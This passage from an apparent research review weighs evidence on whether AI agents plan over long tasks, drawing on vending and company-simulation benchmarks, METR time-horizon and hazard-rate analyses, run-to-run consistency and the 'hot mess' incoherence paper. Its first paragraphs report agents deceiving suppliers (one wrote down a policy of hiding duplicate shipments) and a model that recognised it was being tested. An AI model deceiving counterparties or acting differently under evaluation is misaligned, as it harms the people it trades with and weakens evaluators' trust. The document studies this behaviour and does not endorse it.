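Results have improved greatly since then. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the original test with one that lasts a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes in its summary *Vending-Bench 2* that the new version also adds difficulties such as suppliers who work against the agent. On a leaderboard from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came first, averaging $15,514.70 over five runs, again from a start of $500. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026)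 reported averages over six runs of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. An agent could hardly reach average balances like these if it usually gave up after a few weeks, though some individual runs may have gone badly.

All three of those models also deceived their suppliers. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote down a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Writing down a policy can help an agent stick to a decision over a long run, so execution coherence can serve bad conduct as well as good.

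Agents that do worse on the new test mostly seem to stray from their plans. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as blaming GPT-5.1's poor result on too much trust in its suppliers. In one case, the model paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, it came twelfth after recognising the test and remembering the paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. An agent that thinks it is sitting an exam may be aiming at something other than profit, but Claude kept trading, so excessive caution seems the likelier explanation.

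*AutoVend* (2026), a paper on another vending test, points out that the final balance in such tests reveals little about why an agent failed. A Claude agent that ran a real kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices ruined the business after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The loss alone doesn't show whether the agent had misjudged what would sell or had stopped trying to make a profit.

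*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives more detail about what agents did during their runs. Sixteen models each ran a simulated software company for 500 days, with three runs per model. An agent began with $1 million and no customers, and had to manage prices, advertising, research and much else while its competitors improved. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

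These agents mostly kept their aim. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in its best run, as an agent should on Bratman's account. Claude Opus 4.8 became passive once it had built up some cash, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned early to cutting costs and waiting. Hoarding cash is often a poor way to make more, but the agents were scored on their final cash, so this looks more like bad strategy than a new objective. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed in business for all 500 days in every run but still lost most of their money.

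The software helped the agents keep their aim. At the start of each simulated week, it erased the record of their actions and left them only their standing instructions and a file of their own notes. Chen and colleagues did this because other available software did not manage the record reliably enough over 500 days. An agent that took poor notes could lose track of its strategy, but it saw its objective again every week. The agents' execution coherence therefore came partly from the software, not just the language model.

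A simple program with fixed prices, a few rules and no language model made $15.8 million, more than any of the agents. The researchers gave it an advantage by trying many settings and reporting the best. Still, like a thermostat, it stuck to its rules perfectly without comparing outcomes.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days. The agents should have done better if their main problem was losing track of what they were doing over a long period, but none of the models tested this way finished with more than it started with. Poor business judgement is the more likely explanation, although a 50-day limit also leaves less time for early spending to pay off.

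## How errors build up over a long task, and how agents recover

An agent that sticks to its plan can still fail, because a long task gives it many chances to make a mistake. In the simplest model, a task is a chain of n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability s, errors at different steps are independent, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes the task with probability sⁿ.

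If s is 0.99, the agent completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Error compounding is this fall in the chance of success as the number of steps grows.

By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

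### Adding recovery

In most real tasks, an agent can recover from a wrong step. Suppose it notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage. Its chance of getting past each step is then 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r). If s is 0.99 and r is 0.9, it makes an unrepaired error on one step in a thousand and completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repaired none. If it repairs half of its errors, it completes the task 61% of the time.

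Repairing 90% of errors therefore raises an agent's success rate as much as making a tenth as many. An agent that often makes errors but usually corrects them can succeed as often as one that rarely makes errors but never checks its work.

The formula simplifies recovery, which requires the agent to notice the error, work out what to do about it and still be able to do it. The travel agent noticed the hotel website's error because it appeared on the screen, but missed that it had booked the wrong week because the website accepted the booking as normal. Comparing the confirmation with the date of the meeting would have revealed the mistake, and a free cancellation would have made it harmless. Repairs also add steps, which can introduce new errors. The agent entered the wrong week while it was recovering from the website's error.

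Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of the compounding argument at a New York University debate in March 2023. Sinha and colleagues cite his slides, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun argued that if every token has some fixed chance of introducing an error that can't be corrected, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong.

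The algebra in LeCun's argument is sound, but the conclusion depends on how often a token puts an answer beyond repair. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time can make only about seven fatal errors per million tokens. Agents now complete tasks of that size. Many of their wrong tokens are harmless, and models that reason before answering often correct an earlier line. The argument therefore doesn't show that long outputs must fail, although LeCun has other doubts about language models that these points don't address.

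### When errors lead to more errors

In the step model, the agent's error rate also stays constant throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each AI model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

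All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. An agent with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on, even though the researchers scored each addition separately, so that a model was not penalised for starting from a wrong total.

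Two possible causes were the growing length of the record and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Every model, including the largest, did worse as the researchers inserted more errors.

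Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They say it happens because a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes. The goal drift that Arike and colleagues found may have a similar cause.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because the record contains no errors until then. It makes recovery harder, since the agent becomes less accurate just after making a mistake. This matters a great deal in tasks where the agent could still correct the mistake, though little in an exercise where one wrong total already counts as failure.

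Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models' training rewards success and not just likely text, and the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts fresh. The second explanation fits their finding that deleting the earlier record also helped models that don't reason first. Telling those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

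Reasoning also allowed much longer chains within a single turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the step model, GPT-5's result implies about one fatal error in 10,000 steps.

Adding numbers is much simpler than booking a trip, and the researchers say that doing well on their exercise is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But they also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one in which agents shop online. The exercise is useful for assessing the planning condition mainly because it doesn't require the models to plan. They were given the right plan and still failed, so a failure on a long task can be entirely a failure of execution.

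### Time horizons

Few real tasks have a known number of steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

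A horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works on it. An agent might finish a person's week of programming in an afternoon, so a one-week horizon doesn't show that it could stick to a plan for a week.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds, and many of the longest took eight hours or more. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks took people. GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Over those six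 years, the best horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

An agent's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. An agent that completed half of the tasks that took a person two hours could therefore reach 80% only on tasks that took 20 to 30 minutes. The size of that gap became the main evidence in a debate about how agents fail.

### Ord's constant hazard

A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is the same for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is the step model with minutes in place of steps. As in radioactive decay, each agent then has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth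 of three-hour tasks.

In Ord's model, the 50% horizon also determines the 80% horizon. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting through one stretch of work, its chance of getting through three stretches of that length is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. The exact ratio is the logarithm of 0.8 divided by the logarithm of 0.5, which is 0.32. By the same method, the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

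For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this close enough to his predicted ratio of about a third, given how noisy the measurements were. But across many models, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is always a larger gap than he predicted. Random noise in each model's score would not explain this well, though a few odd tasks could, since every model attempted the same ones.

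Ord cautiously inferred from the fit that agents are probably not very good at recovering from mistakes. If long tasks consist of many smaller ones and the agent must succeed at all of them, success rates should fall in just this way. The step model shows that this inference is weak, because a constant hazard is compatible with excellent recovery if the agent recovers equally well throughout the task. For example, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors at every stage has a constant hazard, ten times lower than that of an agent that repairs none.

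Human success rates fell more slowly than Ord's model predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human figures mix people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

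### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Early in 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which statisticians often use for the lifetimes of machines. It gives an agent's chance of completing a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). A larger λ means the agent can manage longer tasks. The hazard stays constant during the task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

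Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the assumption of a constant hazard. A curve with two adjustable numbers always fits at least as well as a curve with one, but Ord thought it telling that every model's k differed from 1 in the same direction and by a statistically significant amount. Most models had a k of around 0.6, while humans had a k of about 0.37, so if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Newer models had a lower hazard overall but about the same k.

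METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull. The table below compares success rates under the three curves for an agent with a given 50% horizon. The Weibull column uses a k of 0.6. The log-logistic column uses a slope at which the 50% horizon is 5.7 times the 80% horizon, a ratio within METR's range.

| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
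|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| One-tenth | 93.3% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35.0% | 36.5% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6.3% | 13.7% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are close together in the middle, where most of the data are, but diverge at the ends. When both are fitted to METR's data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon (the length of task that agents complete with 99% reliability) one twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does. Ord concludes that nobody knows what the 99% horizon is, although much useful work requires at least 99% reliability.

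If the hazard actually fell during a task, it might mean that an agent is most likely to fail while it is still working out what the task requires, and that it usually finishes once it has a workable plan. But success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this.

### Why the curve cannot settle it

However, METR's tasks vary in more than length. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. Each hour, it fails in 10% of the easy runs that have not already failed and 60% of the hard ones, so the hazard is constant within each group. The agent completes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 40% of hard ones, or 65% overall. Its overall completion rate is 48.5% for two-hour tasks and about 40% for three-hour tasks.

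Someone who saw only the overall rates would calculate that 35% of the agent's runs fail in the first hour, 25% of the remainder in the second and 18% of those left in the third. The hazard would seem to fall by almost half, although no task gets safer as the agent works on it. The overall rate falls because most of the hard runs fail early, so easier runs make up more of those that remain. Demographers have long known the same problem: the frailest people die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even though nobody is growing healthier.

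Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) made it precise in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Whenever an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, a suitable mix of constant-hazard tasks would produce exactly the log-logistic curve that METR fits. METR's original range of four to six times shorter meets this condition. A mix of tasks with rising hazards could also produce the same curve. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied their difficulty, and a Weibull fit returned a k of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that changed Ord's mind.

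Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 of METR's tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The same unevenness affects a hazard rate measured per human minute.

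### Comparing repeated runs

As a remedy, Zhao proposes looking at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. In the example above, two runs both succeed on 81% of the easy one-hour tasks and 16% of the hard ones. The average is 48.5%, exactly the rate at which a single run completes a two-hour task. The rates match because, with a constant hazard, the chance of failure is the same over two separate hours of work as over two consecutive ones.

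If the hazard fell during a task, an agent would be less likely to fail in the second of two consecutive hours than in a fresh first hour. Two successes at one hour would then be rarer than one success at two hours. They would be more common if the hazard rose. This comparison works for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data releases, which cover 170 and 228 tasks (155 in common) and tens of thousands of runs. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a decline, not as evidence that there is none.

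But for all five of the most capable models in the older release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard. On the median estimate, a model was about as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in a single run of a task lasting an hour and 20 minutes. The results for the newer release were less clear. Nine of its ten most capable models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

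These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One is that two runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault ruined both, they would agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the test would wrongly indicate a rising hazard. Zhao partly addressed this by comparing runs that METR had started at different times. The test still indicated a rising hazard for all five models in the older release, but for only three of the five that Zhao could test this way in the newer one. The test also requires tasks of different lengths to have the same mix of difficulty, and the statistical method relies on METR's log-logistic curve being roughly right.

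Another assumption is that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. METR never observed the same task at two lengths. Eight-hour tasks may be harder than one-hour tasks from the first minute, perhaps because they involve larger programs. Success rates would then fall quickly as tasks got longer, even if no agent became more error-prone as it worked. Zhao suggests running agents on longer and longer portions of the same task and inserting errors along the way, much as Sinha and colleagues did in their arithmetic exercise.

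Zhao is the sole author and reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, so the estimates would benefit from an independent check. The argument about mixed tasks is better supported because it follows from long-established results. Nobody yet has good evidence that agents become safer as they get further into a task, and weak evidence suggests that the strongest models of 2025 became less safe.

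### The latest horizons

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but they continue a trend that METR had already reported.

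The new measurements include much longer tasks. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its previous set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. If an agent completes nearly every task in a test, the test can show that the agent's horizon is long but not how long it is.

The human completion times are another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to a 40-hour horizon, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The times also depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave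 some of METR's own programming tasks to outside contractors, who took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

METR's new results also show a weakness that a single time horizon does not capture. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The long horizons come mainly from tasks whose results a program can check, which are also the easiest tasks to train a model on.

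An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete at least 80% of six-hour tasks on any of the three curves in the table. Reported completion rates from real work are much lower. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI says its coding agents now complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

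Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this sort of evidence that forecasts based on METR's measurements greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. He thinks that tests with mechanical scoring favour clear-cut tasks, whereas real work is messy. He is right that a one-week horizon does not carry over to ordinary work inside a company. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which would affect its figures. If people give a better agent harder work, its success rate will understate its progress.

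OpenAI's figures also illustrate Zhao's argument. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would become about 21% on the longer ones. The actual figure was 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run models for users. Given that variation, a mix of easy and hard tasks could easily explain the higher figure, even though it looks like a falling hazard when taken alone.

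### What repairs reveal about planning

A low success rate on long tasks is not in itself evidence against planning. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and never recovers from a mistake will fail at 63% of 100-step tasks, even if it chose every step by thinking about what the plan required.

Changes in the hazard during a task are hardly more informative. A falling hazard might come from an agent that gradually comes to understand its task, but it might also come from ordinary software that crashes immediately on wrongly formatted input and otherwise runs to the end. A rising hazard might mean that a planner's earlier mistakes are confusing it, or that the later parts of the task are harder.

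An agent's response to an error is better evidence of whether it plans. To notice an error, an agent has to compare what happened with what it expected or needed. That isn't enough for planning, since a thermostat also corrects departures from its target. The surrounding software may also retry failed steps, whatever the language model does. A planner, by contrast, chooses its repair by considering the rest of the plan.

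Suppose the only hotel within walking distance of the meeting is full. A simple program might try the same hotel again or book the next one on the list. A planner would check whether the traveller could stay further away, take a taxi and still arrive by two o'clock without spending more than $900. It would also ignore errors that don't affect its goal. If the airline's website failed to save her choice of seat, a planner might not fix it, because she would still arrive at the same time.

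Agents have become better at this kind of response. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model trained to reason. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failed runs, while o1 did so in two. One would expect this repetition from a system that doesn't use the result of an action to choose its next step. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the change in how the models failed is easier to trust than the exact numbers.

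A failed attempt to recover from an error can still be evidence of planning. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close its vending business over a delivery that hadn't arrived yet, its response ruined the run, but it followed from the model's mistaken explanation of the problem. An agent that kept trying to fill the machine every morning, without trying to explain why it couldn't, might have made more money once the goods came, but there would have been less evidence that it was planning.

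## Whether inconsistent failures show that no goal is pursued

If an agent books the wrong week for a trip in every run, one naturally looks for whatever is steering it there. If it books the wrong week in one run, sends the traveller to the wrong city in the next and then forgets the hotel, one might conclude that nothing is steering it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reason in roughly this way in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They measured how much the errors of AI models vary between runs, and they predict that advanced systems failing at complex tasks will probably fail "in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal".

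Whether an agent pursues a goal when it fails matters for the planning condition because planning requires an objective. If a failed run served no goal, the agent wasn't planning during that run, and an agent that fails often would plan only some of the time. Whether varied failures support the conclusion that no goal was pursued depends on what "coherent" means.

### Three senses of coherence

People call an agent coherent if it makes few errors, if repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, or if its steps within a single run all serve one aim. The second is cross-run consistency, and the third is close to what Carlsmith calls execution coherence.

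An agent can have any of these without the others. One agent might read American dates as day-first and book the wrong day in all ten of its runs. It makes an error every time, but its outcomes never vary and every step is directed at booking the trip. A second agent might look for the right flight in every run, meet a different obstacle each time and get past it in five of the ten runs. Its outcomes vary as much as possible, but its aim stays the same. A third might start by searching for flights, switch to reading weather reports and book nothing in any of its ten runs. Its outcomes are perfectly consistent, but it has hardly any aim.

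Steadiness of aim is the sense of consistency most relevant to planning, since Carlsmith's definition requires that a system's objectives help predict what it does. But most of the evidence is about cross-run consistency, because it is much easier to measure. Researchers only have to repeat a task and record the results.

### How consistent agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task.

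Two agents can both succeed in half of their runs and get different scores. If an agent solves the same half of its tasks every time and never solves the rest, p is either 1 or 0 for each task, so (2p − 1)² is always 1 and the agent scores 1. If an agent solves every task half the time, p is always 0.5 and it scores 0. An agent that solves each task nine times out of ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails every task also scores 1, so a high score doesn't show that an agent is capable.

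Rabanser and colleagues applied this and other measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. With so few runs, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs often split unevenly by luck.

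The researchers also reduced variation by setting the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero where the provider allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the calculations and server load. Agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. The overall reliability score combines how consistent agents are, how well they cope with technical faults and rephrased instructions, and how well they judge their own results. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained modest even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more.

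They also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. They conclude that agents need more stable planning and execution. That may be right, but variation in the order is weak evidence against planning if each order makes sense. A person could book the flight before the hotel on one trip and after it on the next, and have planned both trips equally carefully.

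After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. But an agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often an agent reports more confidence on a task it completed successfully than on one it failed. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it didn't improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

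An agent can pursue a goal and still leave its mistakes uncorrected, partly because it can't reliably tell failure from success. If the travel agent couldn't distinguish its failed run from a successful one, it had no reason to go back and check.

### Failures that depend on the task

METR's records suggest that an agent's success is not largely a matter of luck, despite its modest consistency. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often a model's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed. If an agent had an even chance of success in every run, eight runs would all end the same way less than 1% of the time.

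Runs would often agree anyway, because most models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a few seconds and most fail at tasks that take many hours. To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous if runs were independent and a task's length alone determined a model's chance of success. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks that take a person equally long must therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for a given model, unless something else made the runs agree.

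Merlet Echavarría, cited by Zhao, calculated the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding in four out of four runs on METR's original tasks. On average, this length is 2.33 times shorter than the model's ordinary 50% horizon. It would be roughly five to nine times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the model and its runs were independent, so repeating a task adds much less risk of failure than it would under those assumptions.

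As with Zhao's test, runs could also agree because they shared a technical fault or because the model's output hardly varies. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) provides some evidence on this from experiments in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other, and the number of times it solved each task correlated at 0.92 between sessions. A fault in a single session could not produce that pattern.

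These records also separate failures from successes, which METR's unanimity figure combines. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and sometimes solved the other 35. About 81% of its failed runs were on tasks it never solved. Its successes were less concentrated, with two-fifths on the tasks it always solved and the rest on tasks it sometimes failed.

Much of an agent's failure therefore depends on which task it has, and a low overall success rate need not mean that it acts erratically. However, consistent failure doesn't show that an agent is pursuing a goal, any more than inconsistent failure shows that it isn't. The task may be too hard, or the scoring may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that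 answers correctly every time will be marked as failing every time.

### The hot mess hypothesis

The idea that Hägele and colleagues tested comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote their paper. He proposed that as things become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become more of a "hot mess", meaning that it is less well described as the pursuit of a single goal. His evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for coherence.

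The survey is weak evidence because the raters disagreed widely about coherence. A large company may also seem less coherent than a thermostat because it has more goals, even though it is much better at achieving them. The 2026 paper uses measurements instead of opinions.

It relies on a standard way of splitting an error into bias and variance. Suppose someone asks a model 30 times for a distance that is really 100 miles. If the model always answers 110, its average answer is off by 10, so its squared bias is 100. Its answers don't vary, so its variance is zero. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average answer is exactly right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 100. Both models have the same average squared error, because

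error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. The model that always answers 110 has an error-incoherence of 0, and the model that alternates has an error-incoherence of 1. Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split that suits multiple-choice questions, and two other versions gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software. The researchers also asked questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

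Their most robust result is that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned or acted for longer, across the tasks and models they measured. They grouped questions by how much reasoning a model used or how many actions it took.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose with size, though the researchers call that trend noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, so a rise in error-incoherence meant only that variance accounted for a larger share of the remaining error.

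Hägele and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long sequence of actions accurately. But every training example came from a program with that one objective, so the experiment shows how well models learn to follow a goal that is clear from the data, and gave them no opportunity to learn a different one.

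Combining several answers, known as ensembling, made errors less random. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to 23%.

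An agent usually can't use this method on its actions in the world, because it can't book ten different flights and average them. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions that can't be undone. An agent could still compare ten plans before booking, but that wouldn't help with mistakes it makes afterwards.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and will be less likely to involve consistently pursuing a misaligned goal. In their accompanying blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

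### What a share of error leaves out

The day-to-day safety of such a plant would depend on how often each kind of failure happened, which error-incoherence does not measure. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, which would have an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%. He asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals against his interests.

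For example, suppose one agent fails in 10% of its runs, and in 1% of those failures it competently pursues the wrong goal. Another agent fails in only 1% of its runs, but 10% of its failures are of that kind. Both agents would competently pursue the wrong goal in an average of one run per thousand. Forecasts about power-seeking depend on this rate, and calculating it requires the overall failure rate as well as the share of failures that are of this kind.

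In pass-or-fail tests, the share of error due to variance also depends directly on ability. Hägele and colleagues scored the agents' SWE-bench programs by which tests they passed. Suppose an agent passes a certain test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p. The average result falls short of 1 by 1 − p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)², which leaves a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing variance by error gives p, so error-incoherence on any single test equals the pass rate. An agent that passes nine times out of ten therefore has a higher error-incoherence (0.9) than one that passes once in ten (0.1).

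For the small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, only about 7% of the error came from variation between runs. The same formula counts the other 93% as bias, which Hägele and colleagues associate with misalignment, but the obvious explanation is that the agent couldn't do most of the tasks. RobertM makes the same objection to the experiment with small trained models, arguing that bias from a lack of ability is not the same as bias from a tendency to do something else.

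Multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, because a model can vary between several wrong answers and so combine low accuracy with high variance. But they give a model little opportunity to reveal a bad objective. On a chemistry question, a model that sought power would usually have the same reason as any other model to name the right compound, or at least nothing to gain from naming a particular wrong one. Models' errors on such questions are mostly errors of knowledge or reasoning, whatever objectives the models have.

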